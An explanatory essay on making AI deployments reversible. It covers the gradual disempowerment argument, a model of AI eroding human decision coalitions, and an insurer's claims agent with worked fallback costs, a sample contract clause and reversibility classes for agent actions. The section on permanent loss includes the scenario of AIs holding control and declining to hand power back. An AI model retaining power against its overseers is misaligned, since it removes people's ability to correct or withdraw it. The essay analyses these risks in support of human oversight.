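# Reversibility as a design requirement for AI systems and deployments

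## What it means for an AI deployment to be reversible

Reversibility is the ability to undo what an AI system has done, or to stop relying on it, within a stated time and at a stated cost and loss of service. It is a property of a deployment, meaning one system doing one job in one organisation with its own staff, contracts and records. One company may be able to remove a model in a week while another running the same model cannot remove it at all. Reversibility matters more now that many AI systems work as agents, which use software tools and other people's accounts to carry out multi-step tasks for a person or organisation (the principal).

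Almost every principal has the right to switch its AI off. At common law, a principal can end an agency relationship by revoking the agent's authority, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) extends this idea to software as a contractual "legal kill switch". According to *Delegation Rights* (2026), revoking a program's access to a user's account should cancel its credentials, stop its queued actions and trigger any duty to delete data. Machines can do some of this very quickly. The chipmaker Nvidia states that one of its designs can quarantine a straying agent within milliseconds. But if that agent was assessing loan applications, someone or something else must then assess the next one.

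The legal scholar Noam Kolt, whose work *Law at the Speed of AI* discusses, observes that ending an agent may be costly or impractical when stopping it would cause large economic losses. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe an organisation that has legal authority over a system and physical access to it, but still finds it hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative. Such an organisation lacks practical revocability, the actual ability to take back delegated work. In 1997, the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole drew a similar distinction between formal authority, meaning decision rights on paper, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls information and initiative. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies their distinction to a manager who approves one option from a menu that an AI system drew up. The manager has formal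 authority, but perhaps little real authority.

### Four things to take back

People who call an AI system reversible may mean that they can undo a single action, return to an earlier version of the model, reverse their choice of provider, or take back the work they delegated.

At the level of a single action, an agent can usually undo a change to a server setting, but it cannot unsend an email to the wrong customer. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) bases a rule on this difference. An organisation authorises its agents in advance to carry out known, low-risk, reversible operations, such as collecting logs or preparing a rollback (a return to an earlier recorded state), and sends high-impact, uncertain or irreversible ones to a responsible person.

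If a provider changes the model a lender uses to score credit applications, the system can keep returning outputs on time and in the expected format while they become less and less correct, as Shelby (2026) points out in *The AI Resilience Gap*. Undoing individual decisions will not help much, since the next ones will come from the same altered model. The lender needs the old version, which may still exist but be unavailable. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character Anthropic wants its models to have, commits the company to preserving the weights of deployed models (the trained numbers that make up a model) for as long as it exists, except in extreme cases. Anthropic says it does this partly for the models' own possible wellbeing. This commitment does not promise that customers can keep using retired models, so a business that built a process around one version may lose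 access to it even if Anthropic has preserved it.

After restoring the old version, the lender still depends on the same provider. Shelby stresses that an AI system can be accurate, fair, documented and well overseen and still be a "single, unsubstitutable dependency on one external model provider". If the provider fails, even a perfect record of earlier model versions helps little. The lender needs a second provider whose model it has already tried on its own cases. Lock-in, where switching costs keep a customer with a provider it would otherwise leave, makes this harder.

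A lender that can switch AI providers in an afternoon may still be unable to assess loans without one. Taking the work back requires people with the skill, time and permissions to do it. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* calls part of this "takeoverability", meaning whether a newly authorised person can identify the current state of the system, obtain the necessary permissions, stop high-risk agents, restore service and assume responsibility. Skill takes the longest to restore, even with money to spend, and good automation can make the shortage worse. A calculation in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) illustrates how a better automated checker can leave less human capacity to fall back on.

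Withdrawing an AI system does not necessarily undo its effects. From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning algorithm to flag childcare benefit applications as possible fraud, with dual nationality among its risk factors. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) traces what followed. The authority withdrew the system, which ended the delegation, but a parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families, many of whom had to repay tens of thousands of euros. In more than 1,600 instances, youth-protection services removed children from their homes. Government reports in 2021 showed that redress payments had reached fewer than half of the recognised victims. These payments are a form of compensation, which makes up for effects that nobody can exactly undo, such as the years these families lost.

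An irreversible action, however, does not necessarily make the whole deployment irreversible. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and notes that losing it at a lower, less crucial level does not necessarily mean losing it at a higher one. A bank that cannot recall one misdirected email, for example, still controls its lending. A vendor's assurance that a product is "fully reversible" is therefore of little use until the buyer knows which of the four it covers.

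### How sensible delegations add up

Reversibility is required partly as an ordinary precaution against outages. According to Shelby, British financial regulators require firms to set a maximum tolerable disruption for each important service and to stay within it under severe but plausible conditions. A forum post, *Proving human fallback before AI runs the system*, reduces the issue to whether an institution could get through 72 hours without AI if it had to do so this week, under stress.

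The more far-reaching demand comes from AI safety research, above all from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). The paper argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests tolerably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people in order to run. A government that depends on its citizens for taxes and soldiers has grounds to keep them educated and reasonably content, whatever its ideology. The paper points to rentier states, which live on oil or similar revenue, as an example of how governments become more independent of the people they rule when that need weakens.

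AI that does most work better or more cheaply than people would remove the need for them in much of the economy and government. A firm that insists on close human oversight loses business to one that does not, and a state that relies on human officials and soldiers falls behind a rival that automates. People who lose influence in one place then lose it elsewhere, because companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on shaping law and opinion. Attempts to help may also backfire. For example, if the state redistributes the wealth that AI produces, citizens come to depend on the state just as it stops depending on them. Eventually, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes. The paper argues that this could be permanent and could even lead to extinction.

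People can lose control of AI without anyone choosing that result or any AI plotting for it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes control slipping away through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions" while switching the AI off becomes more and more disruptive. An economic model in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* has the same structure on a smaller scale. When people work something out for themselves, they also add a little to the general knowledge that everyone draws on. AI advice improves the decision at hand but reduces that effort. If the advice is accurate enough, and people cut back their effort readily enough, the shared knowledge can collapse, even though each person was right to take the advice. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) starts with the disempowerment of individual chatbot users and connects it to the society-wide scenario.

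The argument of Kulveit and colleagues depends heavily on the condition that machines come to outcompete people in almost every role, including the roles into which displaced workers have moved in the past. Sienicki and Sienicki take the danger seriously but say that delegation alone does not establish permanent disempowerment. People may keep effective decision rights, replacement options and institutions that can revise the arrangement. A reversibility requirement would protect these safeguards, which matter well before anyone knows whether the long-range forecast is right.

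### Why such a loss might be permanent

In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux, a researcher at the American policy research institute, gives three reasons why people who had lost their agency to AI might not recover it. First, the AIs would be in control and might not choose to hand power back. Second, people would have grown dependent on AI and might lack the skills and expertise to regain control even if they had an opening. Third, removing AI from all the decision-making structures it had become part of would be very costly and complex.

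The need for the AIs' consent is a hypothetical future obstacle, since a hospital can drop its scheduling software today without the software's consent. But missing skills and the cost of removal can already keep a single hospital from dropping the software, and its managers can check for both.

The interview draws on *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), which uses social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. The model centers on decisive coalitions, which are sets of members who can settle the outcome if they agree. To take an example that is not from the paper, suppose a committee of five people decides by simple majority. Any three members can carry a vote, so there are ten smallest winning groups, all of them entirely human. If an AI system replaces one person, four all-human groups remain. If AI systems replace two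 people, one group remains, and if they replace three, people can no longer carry a vote without an AI's support. By this count, the first replacement does the most damage even though it looks the most harmless, because it removes six of the ten groups.

Moon and Boudreaux distinguish three ways in which people lose influence over decisions: they drop out of the decision, AIs join the deciding group, or AIs shape which options reach the humans who decide. The third, agenda control, would not show up in a count of the committee's votes, because five people could hold all five votes and still choose only among proposals that a system had selected. In the model, the endpoint of erosion is a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice. A monitor could measure distance from that endpoint, but the model does not establish how far away a real government or company is. Moon and Boudreaux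 also recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which would mean maintaining the necessary expertise and institutional knowledge.

### Why an obedient AI does not settle the matter

Alignment alone does not guarantee that a deployment stays reversible. An AI that reliably does what its principal wants may step aside when told to, but it will also take on more when told to, and the principal may have excellent reasons for asking. Kulveit and colleagues write that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is "not sufficient" to stop gradual disempowerment. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agrees, noting that the scenario does not require AIs to be misaligned, disobey, misunderstand their instructions or collude. People grant them power voluntarily, because those who do so outcompete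 those who refuse.

Mowshowitz also answers the economist Tyler Cowen, who, as Mowshowitz reads him, assumes that people will own every AI and will therefore control it. Mowshowitz replies that many owners will deliberately set their systems to run on their own because that is more efficient. Cowen's objection also seems weak for a simpler reason. An owner who cannot do without a system still legally owns it but can no longer choose to stop using it.

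An earlier paper, *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023), goes further and questions whether a principal's wishes are fixed at all. It simulates people who take recommendations from truthful, non-coercive AI systems aligned with their intentions. When the systems could affect what the simulated people valued, those people's goals shifted drastically, even when the AI's influence was ten to a hundred times smaller than other influences. These toy environments show that such shifts are possible but don't show how often they occur. Still, the results undercut the idea that a person's continuing consent shows that the person could still do otherwise. The paper argues that preserving long-term human agency should be its own objective, separate from doing what people currently intend.

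### The case for letting skills go

However, automation has a long and mostly good record. Machines took over weaving, washing clothes and arithmetic, and hardly anyone wants those jobs back. Banks don't keep clerks trained in long division in case the calculators fail. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) rejects maximal human independence as a goal. It argues that people can delegate some functions with little consequence, while others must stay available because someone has to interpret, contest, supervise, recover or take responsibility. It calls the acceptable state "governable dependence".

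Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines automated narrow tasks and let people move to more complex work, whereas AI may compete with people across nearly all cognitive work at once, including judging when to use a calculator. This argument is good when applied to societies but much weaker when applied to a particular deployment. A firm whose staff forget how to format invoices by hand, for example, has probably lost nothing.

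Keeping a deployment reversible also costs money, and one of the costs rises as the AI improves. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models staff who learn from the cases they handle in which the AI fails, and who lose skill on the cases they leave to it. To hold skill steady, people must work at least a share h = γ / (φπ + γ) of all cases, where π is the AI's failure rate, φ the speed of learning and γ the speed of forgetting. To use invented numbers, if learning is ten times as fast as forgetting, people must work half of the cases when the AI fails in one in ten, and 91 per cent when it fails in one in a hundred. At the lower failure rate, the firm has paid for automation but still needs nearly all of the labour.

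The result depends heavily on the assumption that people learn nothing from correct outputs, though the paper also considers the case where this assumption is dropped. If people learn half as much from checking a correct output as from handling a failure, the 91 per cent in this example falls to about 17 per cent. That sacrifice may be acceptable in a hospital but absurd in a mailroom. Competitors can also avoid it, and Kulveit and colleagues concede that the more value a limit on AI gives up, the stronger the incentive to get round it.

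Requiring everything to be reversible would be expensive, and firms would evade the requirement. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) counts the ability to fall back among the conditions of accountable delegation, and holds that those conditions should be stricter when the stakes are higher. *The Law of Stop* (2026) limits the cost in another way, by proposing that hospitals, banks and utilities owe the people they serve only a defined minimum during an AI interruption. They would have to provide enough service to triage patients, authorise payments or maintain water supplies, but would have no duty to restore it to its earlier level. By that standard, a hospital's AI deployment is reversible if the hospital can triage patients without AI for a week, even if it falls behind on discharge letters.

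## Deciding what must be reversible and writing the requirement

An organisation with forty AI systems can't keep a trained team in reserve for each one, and most don't need one, so someone has to decide which do. Shelby offers a scheme for this, written for British financial firms but usable elsewhere. It is easiest to follow with a particular firm in mind.

A hypothetical home and car insurer receives about 1,000 claims every working day. Its claims department used to employ 125 handlers, who each decided about eight claims a day. An AI agent built on an outside provider's model now reads each claim, checks it against the policy, asks the customer for missing documents, pays small claims and drafts refusals. Thirty handlers remain, mostly for disputes and large losses. The insurer also uses AI to summarise meetings and draft job advertisements.

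### Sorting the deployments

Under Shelby's scheme, the insurer begins by listing every AI component behind each service that its customers depend on. Such lists are often incomplete, because AI comes inside purchased products or a delivery team adds it to a workflow without telling whoever keeps the list. The insurer then rates each component's criticality and substitutability. Criticality is how much damage losing the component would do to an important service. Substitutability is how easily the service could continue without it, and Shelby divides this into three categories. A component is substitutable if the insurer could switch to another model or provider with acceptable effort and delay. It is degradable if the insurer could fall back on something simpler, such as manual work or fixed rules, before the disruption became intolerable. It is irreducible if there is no viable fallback,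 so losing the component means losing the service.

| | Substitutable | Degradable | Irreducible |
|---|---|---|---|
| High criticality | Tier 2 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| Low criticality | Tier 4 | (no tier given) | Tier 3 |

Tier 1, the dangerous tier, calls for assurance from the provider, a plan for leaving, the board's attention, and engineering work to move the component out of the tier. In Tier 2, the firm decides how much disruption it could tolerate without the AI and rehearses the return to the fallback. Tier 3 components need watching because people may start using them for something critical. Tier 4 needs only ordinary monitoring and change control. Shelby's tiers don't cover components that are unimportant and degradable, but these seem to belong in Tier 4, since the firm would lose little without them and has another way of doing the work.

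Shelby applies the scheme to three stylised cases. In one, an AI assistant answers first-line customer queries. It is in Tier 2 because the firm still staffs a contact centre that could handle all of them. If the firm later trimmed the contact centre because it had become quiet, the assistant would drift towards Tier 1 without anyone having decided that it should. In another, a machine-learning model has replaced the fixed rules that a firm used to screen payments. If the firm has scrapped the old rules engine, the model is in Tier 1, and the firm must either accept that openly or pay to keep a set of rules in working order. In the remaining case, a single outside provider supplies the customer assistant, several internal tools and the analysis of new customers' documents. Perhaps none of these uses is critical, but one failure would affect them all, so Shelby assesses the provider as a dependency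 in its own right.

The insurer's meeting summaries are clearly in Tier 4. Its claims agent is critical, but the continuity plan's fallback is to "revert to manual processing", which would make the agent degradable and put it in Tier 2. Under Shelby's fallback doctrine, however, a fallback that is "documented but not resourced is not a control". Human oversight protects the service only if the manual path has staff who can still do the work without the AI and who practise often enough to stay able to do it. Otherwise the fallback would not work, and the component is irreducible whatever the register records. The insurer's thirty handlers could decide about 240 claims a day if they dropped everything else. Whether that is enough depends on what the insurer has committed to deliver, so it cannot finish assigning tiers until it has set a minimum service level.

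The scheme places an insurer with a second AI provider but no handlers in Tier 2, alongside one with handlers but no second provider. These two safeguards are better judged separately, because if both providers' models share a flaw, or a regulator orders a halt to automated decisions, the insurer without handlers has nothing to fall back on. The scheme also measures damage to the service but mostly leaves out damage to the people it serves. A claims department can wrongly refuse a claim and keep running normally. Dataiku, which sells AI governance software, points out that reversing an insurance refusal later may bring compensation but not meaningful restoration, because the customer needed the money at the time. A low-criticality component may therefore still need tight limits on what it does alone. Shelby also concedes that the tiers rest on qualitative judgement, and suggests that future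 work could develop a numerical score for the time and effort of replacing a component.

### What a fallback is worth

Environmental economics offers the most useful tool for deciding how much to spend on the fallback that the claims agent needs. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in the same year, studied choices in which one option permanently rules out the other, as when a government clears a forest for farmland.

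The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its manual on cost-benefit analysis, uses invented numbers to work through such a choice, between keeping a forest and clearing it for farmland. The farmland's value is known, but the forest's is not yet. If the forest proves valuable, keeping it yields 320 in total, against 140 for keeping it one period and then clearing it. If it proves less valuable, keeping it yields 60 and clearing it later still yields 140. Committing at the outset to preserve the forest forever therefore yields only 60 in the bad case, while clearing it at once rules out the 320. A planner who waits can find out which case has arisen and then take the better course, which on the OECD's figures beats both commitments. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis compares only the average values of the two commitments, so it leaves out the value of waiting.

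Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, puts this in general form. If A and B are the uncertain later benefits of two courses of action, then

option value = E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B]),

where E stands for the expected, or probability-weighted average, value. The left-hand term is what the decision maker gets on average by learning first and choosing afterwards. The right-hand term is the best average available to someone who must choose now. The difference is never negative, but it is zero if nothing new comes to light, or if the decision maker can no longer act on it.

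In the claims department, installing the agent is easy to reverse in the first week, when all 125 handlers are still employed. Letting them go is hard to reverse. The insurer could rehire, but slowly and with a less experienced team, much as a cleared forest, in the OECD's comparison, may grow back with a different ecology.

Suppose that over the next year the agent gains £10 million with probability 0.8 and loses £30 million with probability 0.2, the loss being so large because nobody can take over when the agent goes wrong. Its expected value, in millions, is

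0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2.

Now suppose that a working fallback costs 1.5, whether or not the insurer ever uses it, and cuts the loss to 5. The expected value becomes

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 − 1.5 = 5.5.

The option to switch is worth 0.2 × 25 = 5 and costs 1.5. More generally, if p is the chance of failure, the fallback is worth its cost when 25p exceeds 1.5, or when p exceeds 6 per cent. An insurer won't know p with any accuracy, but it only has to judge whether p is above 6 per cent.

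That threshold does not depend on the gain of 10, so making the agent more profitable does not weaken the case for a fallback. The case weakens only if the agent fails less often or loses less when it fails. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) reaches a similar result in a model of a firm that chooses how much to involve its staff in work that the AI does better. The firm aims for a target level of staff skill, which falls as the AI's future failure rate falls. The target does not depend on how well the AI will perform when it works, because staff skill will affect output only when the AI is down.

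The same arithmetic applies to the fallback doctrine. If the fallback works with probability q when the insurer calls on it, the expected saving is 5q, which covers the 1.5 cost only if q is above 0.3. If the fallback never works, the insurer still pays the full 1.5 and the expected value drops to 0.5, which is worse than having no fallback. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) repeats a caution from earlier research that a later choice counts as a real option only if the holder has a credible right to it, a limited downside and a meaningful decision to make when the time comes. If the manual process has no handlers, the insurer has no such decision to make.

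Option value matters much more in some cases than in others. The OECD chapter cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which it mattered much less than getting the ordinary costs and benefits right. It also cites a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, in which the chance to learn before deciding was worth more than 75 per cent of the average amount people would pay. An insurer would do well to spend most of its effort on the estimate of 30, since an error there changes the answer far more than any refinement of the theory.

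### Waiting, or deploying with a way back

Arrow and Fisher's result about the value of learning before an irreversible step depends on what Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls independent learning, meaning that information about the consequences arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land. An insurer can learn a little this way, by reading about other firms' failures, but it will find out how the agent handles its own customers' burst pipes and whiplash injuries mainly by running it. The result therefore doesn't show that the insurer should hold off from AI altogether.

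According to *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2025), learning by doing generally favours faster adoption, because harms come to light sooner and regulators can react to them. The case is stronger if society can reverse the adoption. In a newspaper commentary, the economist Joshua Gans (2024) called for more small experiments while their damage is still easy to limit, and for institutional and infrastructure reforms that would make adoption more reversible. On this view, a reversibility requirement need not slow adoption and may be what makes fast adoption reasonable.

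Tewari, an investor at Omega Venture Partners, models the insurer's choice more directly. A firm can deploy now, run a pilot, or wait to see how AI develops. Deploying now earns money immediately but has a cost the firm cannot recover, and the installed system benefits from only part of later improvements in AI. A pilot earns nothing directly, but the firm learns how to use the technology. Piloting is better than waiting exactly when the expected value of that learning exceeds the pilot's cost. Deploying now is better than either if the firm can benefit from enough of the later improvements, which usually requires being able to swap in a better AI model without rebuilding everything around it. Tewari's model is theoretical and has not been tested on real firms in the paper. For the claims department, it suggests running the agent on one simple class of claim, such as broken windscreens, and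 postponing any dismissals until the results are in. It also gives the insurer a commercial reason, besides the risk of outages, to keep the AI model replaceable.

### When the insurer would rather not pay

So far the insurer has borne the whole loss itself. In reality much of it would fall on claimants, some of them waiting for money to mend a roof. Suppose the insurer bears only 30 per cent of the loss of 30, which is 9, but all of the loss of 5 that remains with a fallback, because that consists of overtime and temporary staff. Without a fallback, the insurer's own expected value is now

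0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 9 = 6.2,

and with one it is still 5.5. The fallback saves the insurer 0.2 × (9 − 5) = 0.8 and costs it 1.5, so it will not buy one, even though the insurer and its customers taken together would be 3.5 better off. The insurer need not be careless or dishonest to decide this way. It would start to want a fallback only if the chance of failure passed 37.5 per cent.

The argument for a mandate is that firms may not bear all the damage they cause to society. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) model how an economy adopts technologies such as generative AI and find that adoption is inefficient in that case.

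Stricter liability might work instead of a mandate. If the insurer had to bear more than about 42 per cent of the larger loss, it would buy the fallback voluntarily, and no regulator would have to specify what a fallback is. But claimants would have to discover that the agent had wronged them and then prove it, and an insolvent insurer may pay them nothing. The mandate, however, would also apply to deployments that don't justify it. With a 2 per cent chance of failure, the insurer would have to spend 1.5 to save 0.5. And an insurer that must have a fallback it doesn't want will look for the cheapest thing that qualifies, which is a document, so a mandate's effect depends heavily on its wording.

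### Writing the clause

A typical requirement might read:

> The insurer shall maintain appropriate human oversight of the claims agent and shall be able to revert to manual processing within a reasonable time.

An insurer with an off switch, a ring binder and no trained handlers could sign this clause in good faith. The University of Oxford's *Business Continuity* glossary, which collects definitions from international standards, describes a test as an exercise that somebody expects to pass or fail. The clause can't be tested in this sense because nobody could fail it.

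A better requirement can borrow from continuity planning. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the US standards institute NIST, requires a contingency plan to identify essential functions, recovery objectives, restoration priorities, metrics and people's responsibilities. For an AI deployment, whoever writes the requirement has eight things to settle.

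The clause should name what the insurer withdraws. If the handlers' search tool runs on the same provider's model as the claims agent, a failure at the provider would take away both, and a clause that covers only the agent would miss the loss of the handlers' main tool. The safest wording covers the widest loss the department has to survive.

The requirement should also say who may order the withdrawal. Continuity planners call this invocation, meaning a declaration that the fallback arrangements must take effect. At least one person with this power should be on duty at all times, and none of those who hold it should need permission from a manager whose budget depends on the agent. It also helps to state when they must use it. Shelby recommends setting tolerances for correctness as well as downtime, so that a firm decides in advance how inaccurate a model can become before it counts as failed.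 The insurer could regularly test the agent on old claims with known answers and treat too many wrong answers as a failure.

"Manual processing" does not describe a state that anyone could return to. For an AI agent, *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lists what a complete recovery package may hold, including the earlier configuration, tool versions, routing settings and any data migration steps. Claims handlers need the equivalent: a current claims manual, working logins and authority to make payments. They also need to know what to do with claims the agent has half finished. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) argues that a recovery decision must cover an action as well as a point to return to, because retrying a task and rolling it back have different preconditions and effects.

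Time to revert, minimum service level and tolerated data loss closely resemble objectives already in use. BSI, the British standards body, publishes a standard on technology readiness that serves three objectives: a minimum business continuity objective, a recovery time objective and a recovery point objective. The minimum business continuity objective is the lowest level of service the organisation accepts during a disruption, and corresponds to the minimum service level. The recovery time and recovery point objectives need some care when an AI system fails.

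A recovery time objective, in the definition that the Oxford glossary takes from the international standard, is the timeframe for resuming an activity at a specified minimum capacity. It must fit inside a longer period, the maximum tolerable period of disruption, after which the harm becomes unacceptable. NIST's *RTO* entry defines it by how long a system's components can be in recovery before the organisation's mission suffers. BCMpedia's *Recovery Time Objective (RTO)*, an entry in a continuity planners' wiki, starts the clock at the disaster and includes the time before anyone declares one. Time to revert starts only when someone decides to withdraw the AI. The insurer therefore has to satisfy

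time to notice + time to decide + time to revert ≤ recovery time objective.

Suppose the insurer judges 72 hours without decisions on urgent claims to be intolerable, and sets a recovery time objective of 48 hours. If it allows 12 hours to notice a failure and 12 to decide, it has 24 left to revert. Staff notice an outage within minutes, but they can take weeks to notice that a model has become less accurate, and by then the insurer has missed its objective. Running the test claims every 12 hours keeps detection within the time allowed, at least for faults that the test claims can reveal.

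The minimum service level must specify both quantity and quality, or handlers can meet it by approving every claim. Suppose the insurer settles on 400 claims a day, with every urgent one decided within 24 hours. If each handler decides eight claims a day, that takes 50 handlers, and the department has 30. The insurer must find another 20 trained people, perhaps former handlers who moved to other departments. If it can't name them, the claims agent is in Tier 1.

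At that level, 600 claims a day go undecided, so a fallback that runs for 20 working days ends with a backlog of 12,000. The fallback has to last as long as the insurer would need to repair or replace the agent. Twenty days is enough if a second provider's model is already tested and ready. If finding one would take three months, the backlog would reach about 36,000, and the insurer would need a higher daily minimum after the first few weeks.

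A recovery point objective is the point to which an organisation must restore its information to resume work. For an ordinary system, meeting it depends mostly on how often the organisation makes backups. The insurer might accept losing an hour of case notes but not any payment records, because without them it could pay the same claim twice. When a model has been wrong for three weeks, however, no data is missing, and the backups include three weeks of bad decisions. The clause should therefore also require the insurer to list every decision the agent has made since it last passed its test, so that people can review them.

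Finally, the clause should state what triggers a new check of the whole arrangement. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* holds that an earlier approval should not silently remain valid after the conditions behind it have changed. In a claims department, those conditions include the model, the agent's powers and the number of people who could take over its work. A trigger tied to headcount would catch the gradual staff cuts that Shelby warns about in the contact centre case.

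Put together, the requirement might read:

> The Head of Claims, the Chief Risk Officer and the duty operations manager may each order the withdrawal of the claims agent and every other tool that uses the same provider's models. One of them must do so if the agent wrongly decides more than 10 of the 200 test claims it receives every 12 hours. Within 24 hours of the order, trained handlers must be working with the current claims manual and their own system access and payment authority, and must reopen each unfinished claim from its last complete record. For at least 20 working days after that, they must decide every urgent claim within 24 hours of its arrival and at least 400 claims in total each working day, with errors in no more than 3% of the decisions reviewers sample. The insurer must not lose any record of a decision or payment, or more than one hour of other case notes. It must list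 for review every decision the agent has made since it last passed the test. The insurer must demonstrate that it can meet these terms before launch, every 12 months, and within 30 days of any change to the model, any extension of the agent's authority, or the number of available trained handlers falling below 50.

Every number in this requirement is debatable, and an insurer with different customers would choose others, but an outsider could establish whether the insurer had broken it. Most of the requirement binds the insurer, because no AI provider can promise that another company's handlers will be ready. The provider does have to give notice of changes to the model. Shelby warns that a model behind an external interface may change version without notice, so the insurer's contract with the provider needs to require that notice. Otherwise, the trigger that depends on it will never go off.

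### When people cannot be the fallback

Some deployments should not have a human fallback. Singh and colleagues note that Waymo's driverless cars have crash rates below human benchmarks and call a remote specialist for guidance when the road is ambiguous. Keeping human drivers in reserve to take over the fleet would be expensive and might well lead to more injuries.

This argument is easy to take too far. The fallback has to be better than the AI as it performs when someone withdraws it, which may be far worse than usual. If a software update makes the cars misread a certain kind of junction, their record from before the update no longer applies. Human drivers might then be safer than the cars, but leaving the cars parked is safer than either, and most passengers can get home some other way. Suspension is a good fallback for a service that can stop, but not for a system that monitors patients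 in intensive care.

Other deployments never had a human team to return to. Suppose the insurer also uses AI to compare each new claim with millions of old ones, looking for organised fraud. No group of handlers ever did this or could learn to. If the tool fails, the insurer can suspend it and accept as much fraud as it had before. A bank that screens payments can't stop screening, so it needs another system, like the reserve set of rules in Shelby's example. That system should be unlikely to fail for the same reason as the AI, so a second product built on the same provider's model would be a poor choice.

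Where none of this is possible, or the cost is out of proportion, an organisation can openly accept that it depends on the AI. Shelby allows this even for a Tier 1 component, provided that the firm explicitly accepts the exposure and manages it. The organisation would be sensible to record who accepted the dependence, how large a loss they expected and when they will reconsider. Accepting dependence is sometimes the right decision for everybody. At a 2 per cent chance of failure, for example, the insurer's fallback would not be worth buying even if claimants' losses were counted in full.

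At 20 per cent, the insurer would still prefer to go without, at claimants' expense. The model of Singh and colleagues has the same limitation as a guide to policy, because it weighs the firm's revenue against its wages and leaves out harm to anyone else. The insurer's directors are entitled to risk the insurer's 30 per cent of the loss, but the other 70 per cent would fall on customers who have not agreed to the risk. That is a good reason to require the insurer to report the dependence to its regulator and set money aside for compensation.

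## Undoing an AI agent's actions and withdrawing its authority

When the insurer withdraws its claims agent, its staff have to review the agent's decisions and work out which of the wrong ones they can still reverse. They also need to make sure that the agent's work has stopped, because payments it has already scheduled may still go out.

### Five classes of action

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts AI agents' actions into five reversibility classes, according to what recovery would take. Each class has a suggested rule for how freely an agent may act. The examples below apply the classes to the claims department.

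| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, since nothing outside the agent changes | Looking up a policy | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | Putting back the exact prior state | Editing an internal note that has a saved earlier version | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action that reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited, knowable cost | Opening a claim record that staff can cancel, though its number stays used | Ask, or draw on a pre-approved budget |
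| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or effort without a known limit | Removing a handler's access to the claims system | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Emailing a medical report to the wrong person | Never act alone |

An action can be undone exactly only if three conditions hold. Someone must have recorded the prior state in full, in a version history or in a copy made before the action. Whoever has to undo the action must already have the authority to restore that state without anyone else's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. For example, an insurer's agent might wrongly lower a repair estimate. If the claims system keeps every version and the agent's account can reinstate the old one, the insurer can restore the estimate exactly, but only until the agent sends the new figure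 to a builder. An audit log that shows the old figure meets only the first condition.

Compensation may not return a system exactly to its earlier state, though the difference can be trivial. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's database tests, they created a table with automatically numbered rows and then deleted it, but the database kept an empty internal table that it had made to track the numbering. A refund that comes too late can leave a much larger difference. Waghmare and Sufi therefore say that having a refund or delete command does not by itself show that the consequences are limited.

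The classes also don't measure how serious an action is. Under the specification, any message deliberately sent to an outsider is R4, even if the sender can delete the stored copy. A request for a missing receipt is in the same class as a leaked medical report. An insurer that followed the suggested rules strictly would need a person to approve every email its agent sent to a customer, which would remove much of the reason for having the agent. Waghmare and Sufi do not intend reversibility to replace an assessment of severity, and the insurer would need both. It could let the agent send routine requests without approval, because they do little harm, and leave refusals to a person.

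### How well the labels hold up

Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI agents to software. They put 333 tools in R0 (changes nothing), 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4 (irreversible). More than half of the 203 tools that change anything are therefore in the irreversible class. These figures don't measure how often agents use the tools.

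The labels are drafts prepared with AI assistance. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them. Of those ratings, 75 matched the draft, 67 were higher and six were lower. The sample included all 31 tools labelled restorable (R1). Sufi kept one in that class and moved 15 to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. The review was hardly independent, because Sufi is a coauthor and approved most of the ratings in batches after an AI had proposed them. Waghmare and Sufi do not treat the match rate as a measure of accuracy. Many of the differences came from assumptions about whether an outsider might notice a change and who could reverse it, and an insurer's own staff could easily differ over the same points. An R1 label is best treated as a claim that the insurer has to test on its own systems.

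Tool makers can attach their own hints, for instance that a tool is read-only or destructive. When Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into their classes, the result differed from the draft label for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare. The hints cannot express compensation, so none of them produced an R2.

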